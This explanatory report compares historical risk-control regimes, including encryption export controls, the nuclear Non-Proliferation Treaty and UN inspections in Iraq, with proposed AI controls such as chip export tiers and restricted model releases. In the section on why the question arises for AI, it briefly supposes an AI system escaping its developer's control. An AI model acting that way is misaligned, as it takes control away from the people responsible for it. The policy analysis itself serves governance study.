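# Historical risk-control regimes that caused harms of their own, and what they suggest for AI governance

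## What risk-control regimes are and how their harms are counted

A risk-control regime is a standing set of rules, monitoring and penalties meant to prevent a danger. Examples range from speed limits, enforced with cameras and fines, to the treaties against the spread of nuclear weapons. Hood, Rothstein and colleagues (1999), in *Where risk society meets the regulatory state*, describe such regimes as bundles of "director", "detector" and "effector" activities, which roughly means setting standards, checking whether people keep to them, and acting on those who do not. Hood, Rothstein and Robert Baldwin later compared nine British regimes, for dangers as different as dog attacks and pesticide residues in drinking water. They found no uniform approach even within one country, according to a *Brief book review* (2019) of their book *The Government of Risk*. The claim that "regulation" in general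 helps or hurts is therefore too coarse to test, and anyone looking for harm has to trace it regime by regime.

Five regimes have left an especially full record of damage alongside whatever good they did:

- The nuclear nonproliferation regime rests on the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968 and recognises five nuclear-weapon states. All other members promise not to acquire such weapons and accept safeguards, the accounting and inspections by which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that nuclear material stays in peaceful use.
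- After the Gulf War of 1991, the United Nations Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its weapons of mass destruction (WMD: nuclear, biological and chemical weapons) and sent inspectors to check. In 2003 the United States and its allies invaded on the claim that Iraq still had such weapons, and found no stockpiles.
- From 1920 to 1933 the US Constitution banned the making, selling and transporting of alcoholic drinks. Drinking itself stayed legal, and illegal suppliers took over much of the trade.
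- Drug prohibition is the worldwide system of treaties and criminal laws against heroin, cocaine and many other drugs, with the UN's Single Convention of 1961 at its centre. Most of it is still in force, and suppliers have kept adapting to it.
- After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the United States widened its agencies' powers to collect communications and records in the search for terrorists. One programme gathered Americans' telephone records in bulk until Congress ended it in 2015.

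### Failure, cost and new damage

People often confuse three complaints about a regime: that it did not stop the danger, that it was expensive, and that it caused new damage. American controls on encryption drew all three, so they are a useful case for telling the complaints apart. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), a report for the research organisation RAND, describes their history. Encryption scrambles data so that only the holder of a key can read it. In the 1970s the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, feared that good encryption would spread abroad and stop it from reading what it intercepted. For about two decades the government classed encryption products as munitions. It refused to allow the export of stronger products unless they reserved a key for authorised requests.

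The controls probably slowed the global spread of strong encryption, but they failed in that motivated users got it anyway, and those users may have been the ones who worried the security agencies most. (Vermeer defines governance failure more narrowly, as a bad outcome that results from a breach of the existing controls.) There is also some evidence that American software firms lost market share to foreign rivals who faced no such restrictions. That loss is a cost of running the regime, and a government could in principle have decided to accept it.

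The export rules, a national security policy, also made communications less secure. To comply with them, engineers wrote an optional weak mode, called "export-grade" encryption, into technical standards that everyone used. The government dismantled most of the restrictions within a few years of 1996, but the weak mode stayed in the standards and left flaws that attackers could exploit. Researchers were still finding related flaws in 2023, in a radio standard that public safety organisations use. This is a harm of control, meaning damage that would not have happened without the regime, as distinct from the regime failing to work.

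Cost and harm overlap, since lost sales hurt people too. In *Managing the Iatrogenic Risks of Risk Management*, the legal scholar Jonathan Wiener (1998) similarly distinguishes the new risks that an intervention creates from the ill health that follows when a rule makes people poorer. Keeping the complaints separate is useful because their remedies differ. Stricter enforcement may rescue a regime that is failing, but it may increase the harm if the regime itself is causing it.

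### The accounting

*Risk vs. Risk* (Graham and Wiener, 1995), a collection of case studies from the Harvard Center for Risk Analysis, is the standard account of how reducing one risk can raise another. It calls the risk a policy sets out to reduce the "target risk" and the risk the policy raises in doing so the "countervailing risk". Car airbags are a clear example. Wiener cites federal figures from 1997 showing that, since the 1980s, driver-side airbags had saved 1,500 lives and killed 19 drivers, while passenger-side airbags had saved 164 lives and killed 32 children. Both saved more people than they killed, but driver-side airbags saved about 79 people for each one they killed, and passenger-side airbags about five. A net total of lives saved also hides the fact that those killed on the passenger side were children.

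Wiener uses the same case to distinguish two kinds of improvement. Weakening the airbags saves some children but fails to save some adults, which only moves harm from one group to the other. A "smart" airbag that protects both groups avoids this tradeoff. So finding that a control causes harm is not by itself a reason to repeal it, because a better design may exist.

For any regime the sum is simple to write down:

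net effect = harm prevented − harm caused = (D₀ − D₁) − (H₁ − H₀)

D is the damage from the danger the regime targets, and H is all other damage the regime might affect. The subscript 1 marks what happens with the regime, and 0 marks what would have happened without it. But nobody ever observes D₀ or H₀.

An invented example shows how much hangs on them. A city bans a cheap heating fuel whose fumes killed 100 people last year, when a substitute fuel killed 5. In the first year of the ban, smuggled fuel kills 60 people and the substitute, now more common, kills 20. The mayor compares the two years and announces a net gain of 25 lives. But last year is not the counterfactual. Suppose, to keep things simple, that the substitute would have killed 5 again in any case:

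| Without the ban, the old fuel would have killed | Deaths prevented | Deaths caused | Net lives saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100, as last year | 40 | 15 | 25 |
| 70, because households were already giving it up | 10 | 15 | −5 |
| 140, because the winter was hard | 80 | 15 | 65 |

The city's death records are the same in all three rows. In the second row, the mayor is boasting about a policy that caused more deaths than it prevented. In the third, a critic who points to the 15 extra deaths is attacking a policy that prevented many more than that.

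The counterfactual matters as much when counting harms. Workers who clean up toxic waste sites sometimes die in accidents. Wiener points out that the harm from the clean-up law is the difference between the risk of that work and the risk the same workers would have run in other jobs, rather than every death on the sites.

For real regimes, the missing numbers are seldom this easy to fill in. President John F. Kennedy predicted that "15 or 20 or 25 nations" might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Vermeer counts ten states that have ever acquired them, including South Africa, which later gave them up. The NPT cannot be credited with the whole gap, because Kennedy's number was a forecast and expense and alliances also held countries back. The wider effort to limit proliferation also included Atoms for Peace, a 1953 American initiative to share civilian nuclear technology. Vermeer judges that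 it probably sped up the spread of weapons, though it also produced much of today's nonproliferation system.

H has to include damage that the regime itself does not monitor. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) argues that regulated companies respond to rules strategically, by moving activities across borders, passing risk to their customers or switching to less visible practices, so a regime can look successful while the harm reappears elsewhere. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) also warns that firms may design around rules in ways that preserve the risk and make it harder to see. Neither work measures how often this happens with AI.

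The harms of risk control are not a general case against it. Wiener, whose article is about side effects, thinks it "almost sure" that risk regulation did more good than harm in the three decades before he wrote. He adds that this is hard to test, because nobody can easily model what would have happened under different regulation.

### Where the harm comes from

In "The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action" (1936), the sociologist Robert Merton gave the classic explanation of why governments build regimes that do damage they did not want. Three of the causes he listed matter most here.

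Ignorance is the most forgivable. The officials who restricted encryption exports in the 1980s could hardly have known which radio systems would carry the weak mode decades later. In cases of error, the knowledge is available but people reason badly from it. Merton's main example is the habit of assuming that an action that worked before will work again in new circumstances. Assuming that regulated companies or drug sellers will simply obey or stop is an error of this type.

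The source Merton called the "imperious immediacy of interest" is wanting the intended result so badly that one does not look at the others. *Risk regulation under pressure* (Hood and Rothstein, 2001) describes a modern version involving blame, in its study of how British agencies managed sex offenders released from prison. Publishing offenders' names might protect children, but it might also provoke vigilantes and drive offenders into hiding, where the police and support services could not reach them. The British authorities kept their register of offenders largely closed, while some American states opened theirs. After the law required police to keep the register, the agencies also adopted formal checklists for assessing risk. These were officially meant to improve decisions, but many of the officials interviewed said that the checklists also gave them a defence if an offender struck again.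 An agency in that position has a strong reason to reduce the risks it will be blamed for, but little reason to count the risks it pushes elsewhere.

Wiener adds that governments divide risks among specialised agencies, so the office that controls the target risk often has no responsibility for the countervailing one. Merton cautioned that unforeseen consequences need not be bad. A government may also foresee a harm and accept it.

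### Why the question arises for AI

People fear that advanced AI could cause harm in many ways. A terrorist could use a model to design a pathogen, an automated attack could hit a power grid, or a system could escape its developer's control. A narrow rule can guard against one of these dangers, but a control that guards against many at once has to act on something they share, such as the chips, the training of models or their release to the public. Hospitals, schools and ordinary businesses depend on the same things, so the control's side effects reach about as far as its protection does. A broad control does not have to cause severe harm, since a duty to report accidents can cover a whole industry and hurt almost nobody, but a mistake in its design spreads widely.

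Large stakes also distort the comparison of benefits and harms. If a control lowers the chance of a catastrophe that would kill 100 million people by one percentage point, it saves a million lives in expectation, which would outweigh most side effects. People can see the side effects but not the reduction in risk. Defenders can therefore justify nearly any control by assuming a larger reduction, and opponents can dismiss the benefit because no catastrophe occurred.

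The AI controls in force or proposed in late 2026 range from limits on chip exports to the monitoring of users. The United States restricts exports of the specialised chips that supply most of the computing power, or compute, for AI. Since November 19, 2026 it has also required licences for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" compute to Chinese companies, and for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exclusion for qualifying American companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau that issued the rule, says it is meant to stop companies from using remote access to get round the existing restrictions. In Congress, the MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model's release, and a draft SAFE AI Act would put government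 evaluators inside AI companies and allow limits on how fast capabilities grow, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Neither is law, but the White House has given leading developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors. Other ideas before Congress include a "kill switch" bill from Senator John Kennedy and a ban on superintelligence sought by Senator Bernie Sanders, according to Stanciuc's *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (2026). International limits with verification remain a proposal. Verification means using inspections, sensors or records to check that each party keeps the agreement. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, suggested a body like the IAEA in 2023. AI companies also monitor their users for signs of misuse and close accounts.

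### The carry-over test

A historical harm is a warning for AI only if the conditions that produced it are present again. Vermeer made an early attempt to list such conditions, comparing nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering by whether each posed security or safety risks, had both civilian and military uses, had high barriers to entry, and involved physical assets a government could control. Nuclear technology met all four conditions. Encryption posed risks and had both kinds of use, but it had low barriers to entry and involved no physical assets to control. Vermeer chose these four technologies because influential people were already proposing them as models for AI. Whether any such set of cases is a fair sample is a separate question.

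The physical condition matters most for the comparison. Inspectors can count fissile material, but nobody can recall an algorithm once it has been copied. AI runs on physical chips, but a trained model is a file, and when a developer releases open weights, anyone with the hardware can run it. Vermeer warns that if people can one day build dangerous models on general-purpose computers, governments may lose control of the hardware, and aggressive controls may then backfire.

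The carry-over test turns this kind of comparison into a routine:

1. Establish the past harm and estimate its size against the counterfactual, along with the benefit of the regime.
2. Describe the mechanism, the chain of events that led from the control to the harm.
3. List the conditions that each link in the chain needed.
4. Check those conditions against a particular AI control, as it stands or as its sponsors propose it.
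5. Look for features of AI that the old case lacked and that could make the harm larger or smaller.
6. Judge whether the harm carries over, and whether a change in design would remove one of its conditions.

The harm in the weak-encryption case depended on two conditions. A rule made producers build a weakness into their products, and shared standards spread that weakness to everyone else and kept it in place after the rule was gone. Chip export rules do not meet the first condition, because slowing a chip down to satisfy a limit creates no vulnerability in other people's systems. A law requiring developers to build a remote shut-off into every copy of a model could meet both, because an attacker who learned to trigger the shut-off could use it against every hospital or bank that relied on the model. Whether it did would depend on the design, especially on who could trigger the shut-off and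 whether a single method worked on every copy.

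## Unequal rules in the nuclear nonproliferation regime and in access to AI

People who propose international limits on AI often take the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) as their model. The treaty is unequal by design, since nearly every country belongs to it but only five members may keep nuclear weapons. Critics hold that this inequality has slowly weakened the cooperation the regime depends on. Defenders answer that no equal treaty was available in 1968 and that this one worked.

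### The terms of the treaty

UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, the text as the United Nations disarmament office publishes it, has eleven articles. Five of them make up the bargain:

- Article I: the nuclear-weapon states promise not to hand nuclear weapons to anyone, and not to help any other state get them.
- Article II: all other members promise not to make or receive such weapons, or to seek help in making them.
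- Article III: those other members accept IAEA safeguards on all their peaceful nuclear material. The article puts no such duty on the nuclear-weapon states.
- Article IV: every member keeps an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy, and members with the technology undertake to share it.
- Article VI: every member undertakes "to pursue negotiations in good faith" on ending the nuclear arms race and on nuclear disarmament.

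Article IX of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had "manufactured and exploded" a nuclear device before January 1, 1967. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China had done so, and no country that built a bomb later can qualify. Article VIII lets each of the five protect its position by vetoing any amendment to the treaty. A member that wants to leave must give three months' notice and name the "extraordinary events" that have put its supreme interests at risk.

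Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them in return for help with nuclear energy and a promise of disarmament. These states can see whether the help arrives, but Article VI sets no date for disarmament, and nobody inspects progress towards it or penalises delay. The International Court of Justice said in a 1996 advisory opinion that the duty includes concluding disarmament talks, but such opinions are not binding.

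The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty had an initial term of 25 years, after which a majority of its members could extend it indefinitely or for fixed periods. Fixed periods would have given the non-nuclear members a chance to make each renewal depend on disarmament, but in 1995 the members extended the treaty indefinitely.

### How consent wears away

*Discord, Reform & the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, a monograph written when the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty was about forty years old, treats consent as the regime's chronic problem, because the treaty cannot survive or adapt without its members' continued assent. A government that joins as a non-nuclear state accepts a permanent disadvantage in exchange for promises. If it stops believing those promises, it has less reason to take on new duties, and even less if it sees the great powers making exceptions for their friends. It may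 then refuse stricter inspections, keep the means to build a bomb within reach (known as hedging), or leave the treaty.

The nuclear states can partly defend their record on disarmament, because the world's stock of warheads has fallen from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s to about 12,000. But the United States and Russia made nearly all of those cuts, and none of the five has given up its arsenal. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range weapons, expired in February 2026. Arms control advocates speak of a "disarmament deficit", as in the Arms Control Association's *The NPT Review Conference Must Address the Disarmament Deficit* (2026).

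India is the best-known case of an exception made for a friendly state. It refused to sign the Nonproliferation Treaty, which it called discriminatory, and in 1974 it tested a nuclear device with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. In response, the main exporting countries formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group. They later agreed to sell reactors and fuel to states other than the five nuclear powers recognized by the treaty only if those states put all their nuclear activities under safeguards. India tested weapons again in 1998. In September 2008 the suppliers, at American urging, exempted it from their rule. India kept its weapons and accepted safeguards only on the facilities it declared civilian, yet it got much of what other countries had received for renouncing nuclear weapons.

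Supporters of the waiver pointed out that inspectors would see more Indian reactors than before, and that India had not passed weapons technology to others. Pakistan wanted the same treatment but did not get it. It has since cited the waiver as one reason for blocking talks on a treaty to end the production of nuclear material for weapons.

Israel has never joined the NPT either, and neither confirms nor denies that it has nuclear weapons. According to research by Or Rabinowitz and Nicholas Miller, discussed in *Article Review Forum 68* (Maddux and Macdonald, 2017), the United States tried to stop Israel, South Africa and Pakistan from building weapons, and when that failed it pressed them to keep the weapons hidden and untested. But it also had other priorities. President Jimmy Carter's defence secretary, Harold Brown, said that the United States still objected to Pakistan's programme but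 would "set that aside for the time being". Macdonald concludes that the research has not overturned the view that the United States went easier on valuable allies.

The clearest harm from the unequal rules is that some members have refused stricter inspections. After inspectors missed Iraq's secret weapons programme before 1991, the IAEA drew up the Additional Protocol, a voluntary agreement that lets them visit more places and ask for more information. In its 2008 defence strategy, Brazil said it would not accept the protocol until the nuclear states made progress on disarmament. Egypt has refused it while Israel remains outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Inspectors can therefore see less in both countries than they could under the protocol. Unequal treatment may not be the whole reason, since Brazil also wanted to protect its own uranium enrichment technology, and governments that dislike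 inspection can use the complaint as an excuse.

There is less evidence that unequal rules led states to keep a nuclear option open or leave the treaty. An older Carnegie Endowment study reported that some Brazilian and Japanese politicians had openly suggested reconsidering nuclear weapons, but neither country has built one. North Korea is the only member to have left. It joined in 1985, and in 1992 IAEA inspectors found discrepancies in its account of its plutonium. It announced its withdrawal in 1993, suspended it, then left in 2003 and tested a weapon in 2006. Its government blamed American threats and pressure from the IAEA. North Korea was probably already hiding plutonium and feared an American attack, so it had reasons to leave even without a grievance about Article VI.

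### Three failed conferences and a rival treaty

Members review the treaty about every five years and adopt the final document by consensus, so a single government can block it. The review conferences of 2015, 2022 and 2026 all ended without a final document. In 2015 the United States blocked consensus over a proposed conference on ridding the Middle East of weapons of mass destruction, and in 2022 Russia objected to references to its occupation of Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant, according to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026).

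The 2026 conference brought diplomats from 130 states to New York for four weeks. On the first day, the United States objected at length to Iran's nomination as one of 35 largely ceremonial vice-presidents. The most damaging dispute was over paragraph 15 of an eight-page draft, under which Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". The American delegation insisted on keeping language that faulted Iran. Iran rejected it and objected that the drafters had dropped an earlier passage condemning American and Israeli attacks on its safeguarded nuclear sites. The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, never put the document forward because he saw no consensus. He called a third failure "disastrous for this regime". Russia's foreign ministry did not consider the lack of a document a tragedy, according to RIA Novosti's *МИД не считает трагедией отсутствие документа на конференции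 по ДНЯО* (2026).

Unequal rules played a larger part in some of these deadlocks than in others. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, observes that each of the three conferences deadlocked over a single regional issue, and argues that future ones should not focus on such issues. That fits 2022 well, when a nuclear-weapon state was protecting itself from criticism of a war. It fits 2015 and 2026 less well. In 1995, Arab governments had accepted the treaty's indefinite extension alongside a resolution calling for a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction, with Israel's arsenal in mind, so the 2015 dispute was partly about an exception for Israel and an unkept promise. In 2026, Iran could complain that two nuclear-armed states, one of them outside the treaty, had bombed a member's inspected sites. But many other members wanted the final document to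 express concern about the IAEA board's finding that Iran had broken its safeguards agreement.

None of the three failures changed anyone's obligations, and members still voiced general support for the treaty in 2026. But in November, *The fault lines that persist six months on* (Khotcholava, 2026) still found disagreements over disarmament, nonproliferation and peaceful uses.

Many governments that had lost patience with Article VI of the NPT wrote a second treaty instead of leaving the first. In 2017, 122 states voted to adopt the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which bans possession, use and threats of use for every member. It came into force in 2021, and no nuclear-armed state has joined. Perera (2026), in *TPNW First Review Conference 2026*, counts 101 states supporting the treaty and nine decisions by consensus at its first review conference, in contrast to three failed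 NPT review conferences. Consensus is easier to reach when the countries that would have to disarm are absent. Almost all of the ban treaty's members have also stayed in the NPT, which suggests that they still value it despite its unequal rules.

### What the treaty may have prevented

The usual evidence that the NPT has worked is that nine states have nuclear weapons today, whereas Kennedy forecast up to 25. More than 30 governments have at some time explored acquiring them. *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, adds that no country has succeeded in producing nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its safeguards. That is true only if read narrowly, because North Korea made some of its plutonium while still a member.

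Comparing members with non-members does not show whether the treaty stops countries from seeking nuclear weapons, because countries choose whether to join. In a hypothetical group of 100 countries, 80 have no interest in nuclear weapons and join the treaty, while 20 are tempted and stay out. If half of the tempted countries start a weapons programme, the rate is 50 percent outside the treaty and zero inside it, even though the treaty has not changed what any country does.

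The political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to address this problem in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016). They used countries' records of joining other treaties to estimate how willing each was to commit to treaties in general, and controlled for this when comparing countries that had ratified the NPT with those that had not. The ratifiers were still less likely to pursue nuclear weapons.

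This is better evidence than a raw comparison, but it has limits. A country may favor treaties in general and still want nuclear weapons. Few countries have pursued nuclear weapons and almost all eventually joined the NPT, so the comparison rests on few cases. It also measures only the effect of ratifying an existing treaty. The treaty's existence could have a larger effect, since export rules and diplomatic pressure reach non-members too. Of 13 earlier statistical studies that Fuhrmann and Lupu reviewed, six linked the treaty with less proliferation and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, which reports that count, raises the possibility in its subtitle that the question is "fundamentally unidentified", meaning that the available data cannot separate the treaty's effect from everything else.

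*Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2015), by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, explains how an unequal regime could have worked. It uses a game-theoretic model, in which each government chooses its best move given what it expects the others to do. The superpowers could coerce a few holdouts but not dozens, so they needed most countries to comply willingly. They also had to act together, both to share the burden of enforcement and, as Maddux and Macdonald report, to keep either from exploiting the other's restraint. The historian Hal Brands adds in the same forum that giving up the bomb is much easier for a country that expects the great powers to stop its rivals from getting one.

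The complaint about inequality tends to leave out a benefit to non-nuclear states, which is that their neighbours also give up the right to nuclear weapons. For most countries, a neighbour's bomb is a more pressing worry than an American one. The historian Leopoldo Nuti thinks the superpowers reached agreement mainly because the Soviet Union had caught up in nuclear strength, and says that strategic priorities prevailed over nonproliferation whenever the two conflicted. Whether or not he is right, the regime relied on cooperation among great powers, and Petrovics (2026) warns that this cooperation has faltered in recent years.

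### A defect or the price of agreement?

According to the Carnegie Endowment (2010), nobody could make the nuclear states give up their weapons or make the others give up the right to build them, so the rules had to serve the core interests of the "have-nots" while tolerating existing arsenals, at least for a time. The realistic alternative in 1968 was probably no treaty, so letting five countries keep their weapons was more a necessary concession than a defect. That defence does not cover everything that came later, because the suppliers chose to exempt India forty years after the treaty opened for signature, and the members chose to give up periodic renewal.

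An earlier American proposal failed over its unequal terms. In June 1946, when only the United States had the bomb, its delegate Bernard Baruch proposed that an international authority own or control all dangerous atomic activity, starting with uranium mining. Other countries would accept inspections and forgo bombs of their own. The United States would share its knowledge in stages and give up its weapons only once the controls were working, and no permanent member of the Security Council could veto punishment for violations. The Soviet Union proposed banning the bomb and destroying existing ones before setting up any system of control. To the Soviet government, the Baruch Plan locked in an American lead, because the Americans would keep their weapons during the transition and their know-how after it. The two sides never agreed, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

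Better terms might not have saved the plan. Stalin had ordered an all-out bomb programme in August 1945, and he was unlikely to welcome foreign inspectors on any timetable. By 1968, however, the Soviet Union was one of the states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty's unequal rules would favour, and it helped to draft them. Two cases cannot establish a general pattern, but they suggest that unequal rules last longer when they favour the countries most able to wreck them.

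### Three classes of access to AI chips

In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which divided the world into three groups for buying advanced AI chips. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* compares the groups to first class, coach and no ticket. The table counts chips in units of the H100, then a standard Nvidia AI chip.

| Group | Who was in it | Access to advanced chips |
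|---|---|---|
| Favoured | 18 close allies, such as Britain, Germany and Japan | Almost no restrictions |
| Middle | About 150 countries, including India, Israel, Poland and Saudi Arabia | Up to about 1,700 per company per year without a licence; about 50,000 per country over 2025–2027, or double that with a government agreement |
| Barred | Countries under a US arms embargo, including China and Russia | None, as before |

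The AI Diffusion Rule was meant to keep the largest computing clusters in the United States and a few allied countries while allowing most ordinary trade, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025). The limit of 50,000 chips would have covered much commercial use in most countries. But the limit, which Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs Loaded Assumptions in US AI Policy* (2025) gives as a fixed total of processing performance, was the same for every country in the middle group. It came to roughly one chip for every 29,000 people in India and one for every eight in Iceland.

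India and Israel complained about their place in the middle group. The rule let governments negotiate a higher cap, but the Carnegie Endowment analysis notes that the rule never mentioned moving up to the favoured group, and that a clearer path would weaken the impression that the policy was designed to exclude poorer countries permanently. The analysis still prefers country groups to the alternatives, but with more countries in the favoured group. *Computational Resource Control*, published by the Indian defence institute MP-IDSA, observes that middle-group countries would have to align with American export policy to get more compute.

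Brookings' *The new AI diffusion export control rule will undermine US AI leadership* (2025) predicted that the rule would push countries to build computing systems without American technology, a response similar to nuclear hedging. The prediction was never tested. On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and told officials not to enforce it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) criticized the rule for "downgrading" dozens of countries to "second-tier status". This is weak evidence of diplomatic damage, since a new administration has good reason to criticize its predecessor's rule, but India and Israel had already complained before the statement came out.

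Repealing the rule took longer. A year later the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive for Congress, decided that the order not to enforce it was a rule that officials should have submitted to Congress. The Diffusion Rule was still legally in effect, according to the law firm Pillsbury. The Commerce Department has since formally repealed it, according to *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (Gayed, 2026).

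Washington also considered requiring American approval for AI chip exports to anywhere in the world, but the department withdrew the draft rule in March 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026). The rule would have put allies on the same legal footing as everyone else by removing their privilege, which is probably not the kind of equality India wanted. The licence rule of November 2026 is unequal in another way. It contains an exclusion for American companies, described by Morrison Foerster, so a Malaysian data centre may need a licence for chips that a nearby American competitor can buy without one.

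### Restricted models and promised benefits

Companies can also create unequal access on their own. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic judged that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was too good at hacking for general release. It gave the model to selected organisations so they could find and repair weaknesses in their software before attackers had similar tools. Epoch AI, a research group, found in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) that the model was much better at exploiting software flaws, though its practical advantage in finding them was unclear. On June 9 Anthropic publicly released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model.

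For about two months, a private company decided which defenders got early access. A hospital or a small country's power company outside the chosen group had to wait and had nobody to appeal to. But a general release in April would have given attackers access too, and the organisations with early access maintain software that many others use. No one has measured either effect. The short duration matters because people accept a temporary delay more readily than permanently unequal access.

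A more ambitious idea is to reward countries for restraint. In *Chips for Peace* (2024), the lawyer Cullen O'Keefe proposed that the United States and its allies regulate their own most advanced AI, share the benefits of safe systems widely, especially with countries that would otherwise miss out, and work together to keep non-members from undercutting them. The name recalls Atoms for Peace, which Vermeer thinks probably sped up proliferation. Unlike the NPT, O'Keefe's plan would require the leading countries to restrain themselves from the start, but it shares the treaty's weakness that poorer members would depend on the leaders to deliver benefits later.

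### Does the harm carry over?

In the nuclear case, inequality did damage where the restricted countries had a lasting grievance and the regime needed something from them that they could refuse. The Diffusion Rule went some way towards creating such a grievance. It favoured a list of friendly countries, with no stated way for others to join, much as the NPT favours the countries that tested nuclear weapons early. But the US government could change its list at any time and abandoned the rule within months, whereas changing the privileges of the five nuclear-weapon states under the NPT requires the consent of all five.

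An export control also needs much less consent than a treaty does. The Diffusion Rule's caps did not require India's agreement. The United States does need help from the few countries that supply chip-making equipment, and the Carnegie Endowment paper warns that Japan and the Netherlands might withhold it if Washington shut its allies out as well. A government that resents the NPT has to risk sanctions or war to build a bomb, whereas one that resents American chip limits can buy Chinese chips or download an open-weights model. Hedging is therefore more likely with AI, though each case is far less dangerous than a new nuclear arsenal. The likely harm from chip tiers is a gradual loss of American influence over how other countries build and use AI.

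The Baruch Plan is the better warning for an AI treaty. China is the country most able to build advanced AI without American help, and every American chip rule so far has put it in the barred group. Export controls can work without China's consent for as long as the lead in chips lasts. A treaty that froze that lead would need China's signature, and China would have the same reason to refuse it that the Soviet Union had to refuse the Baruch Plan in 1946. An AI agreement modeled on the NPT would have to include China among the privileged states, which might satisfy both great powers and leave every other country with the complaint that India made in 1968.

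Anthropic's limited release in April 2026 does not meet the conditions, because it ended quickly and imposed no obligations on those it left out. Limited release would start to meet them if governments wrote lists of who gets access into law and reserved the strongest models for organisations in favoured countries.

Most of the conditions for a bargain like Chips for Peace depend on choices its founders have yet to make. They could publish the standards a country must meet to join the leading group and set deadlines for the benefits they promise, with the members' own restrictions lapsing if the deadlines are missed. They would also have to decide what to share. Remote access to models in a foreign data centre is safer to offer than chips, because the supplier can cut it off if a member breaks the rules. But the supplier can also cut it off over an unrelated trade dispute, and a government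 that fears this will ask for the chips.

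## Inspections that reveal too much or prove too little

Governments that agree to limit a weapon usually want proof that the other side is complying. Inspectors can provide it, but they may see too little to convince the governments that sent them, or learn so much that the inspected country feels less safe. Both happened in Iraq in the 1990s. UN inspections got rid of most of Iraq's banned weapons, yet by the end of the decade it was refusing to let inspectors in, and many governments believed it was still hiding something.

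### Seven years of inspections in Iraq

The UN Security Council adopted resolution 687 on April 3, 1991, at the end of the Gulf War, according to *UNSCOM*, the United Nations' chronology of the inspections. Iraq had 15 days to declare its weapons of mass destruction and all missiles with a range over 150 kilometres. It then had to let outsiders supervise their destruction and accept monitoring afterwards. The Council created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to handle everything except the nuclear programme, which it gave to the IAEA. Inspectors could visit any site without notice.

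In return, Iraq hoped the Council would lift the trade sanctions it had imposed when Iraqi troops invaded Kuwait in August 1990. But the resolution did not make this automatic, as the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer (2023) explained in a lecture based on captured Iraqi records and officials' private papers. The Council would decide whether Iraq had done enough, and several of its members had just fought a war against Iraq.

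Iraq's weapons scientists advised admitting everything at once, because the programmes were too big to hide. Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, who ran the programmes, overruled them and decided that Iraq would declare only what he thought foreigners already knew. Its first declaration, on April 18, listed some chemical weapons and 53 long-range missiles, and denied having a biological weapons programme.

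The plan went wrong within weeks. In June 1991 inspectors tried to stop a convoy carrying equipment for enriching uranium. Iraqi personnel fired warning shots, but the inspectors still took photographs. In September another team found documents about the nuclear programme and refused to give them up, so Iraqi officials kept the team in a car park for four days.

That summer Iraq also secretly destroyed most of the weapons it had not declared, along with records that could have confirmed the destruction. This mistake did the most to undermine its later attempts to prove it had disarmed. In March 1992, according to the United Nations chronology, Iraq admitted to 89 undeclared missiles and to undeclared chemical weapons, most of which it said no longer existed. Several officials later explained to Braut-Hegghammer's sources that they had expected an attack if they revealed more weapons.

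The secret destruction removed the weapons but left no way to prove that they were gone. UNSCOM tried to establish how many warheads Iraq had made or bought, subtracted those that Iraq had fired and those that inspectors had watched being destroyed, and asked where the rest were. If Iraq said it had blown up, say, 30 warheads in the desert without witnesses, inspectors might dig up fragments of only 25, and they could not rule out that the other five still existed.

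Iraq kept obstructing inspectors and then giving way. In July 1992 it kept a team out of its agriculture ministry for about three weeks. It rejected long-term monitoring for two years before accepting it in November 1993. On July 1, 1995, it admitted to an offensive biological weapons programme but denied ever putting the agents into weapons. Five weeks later Kamel fled to Jordan. Iraq's leaders did not know what he would reveal, so they admitted to the weapons as well and handed over a large collection of documents, which they said he had hidden on his chicken farm.

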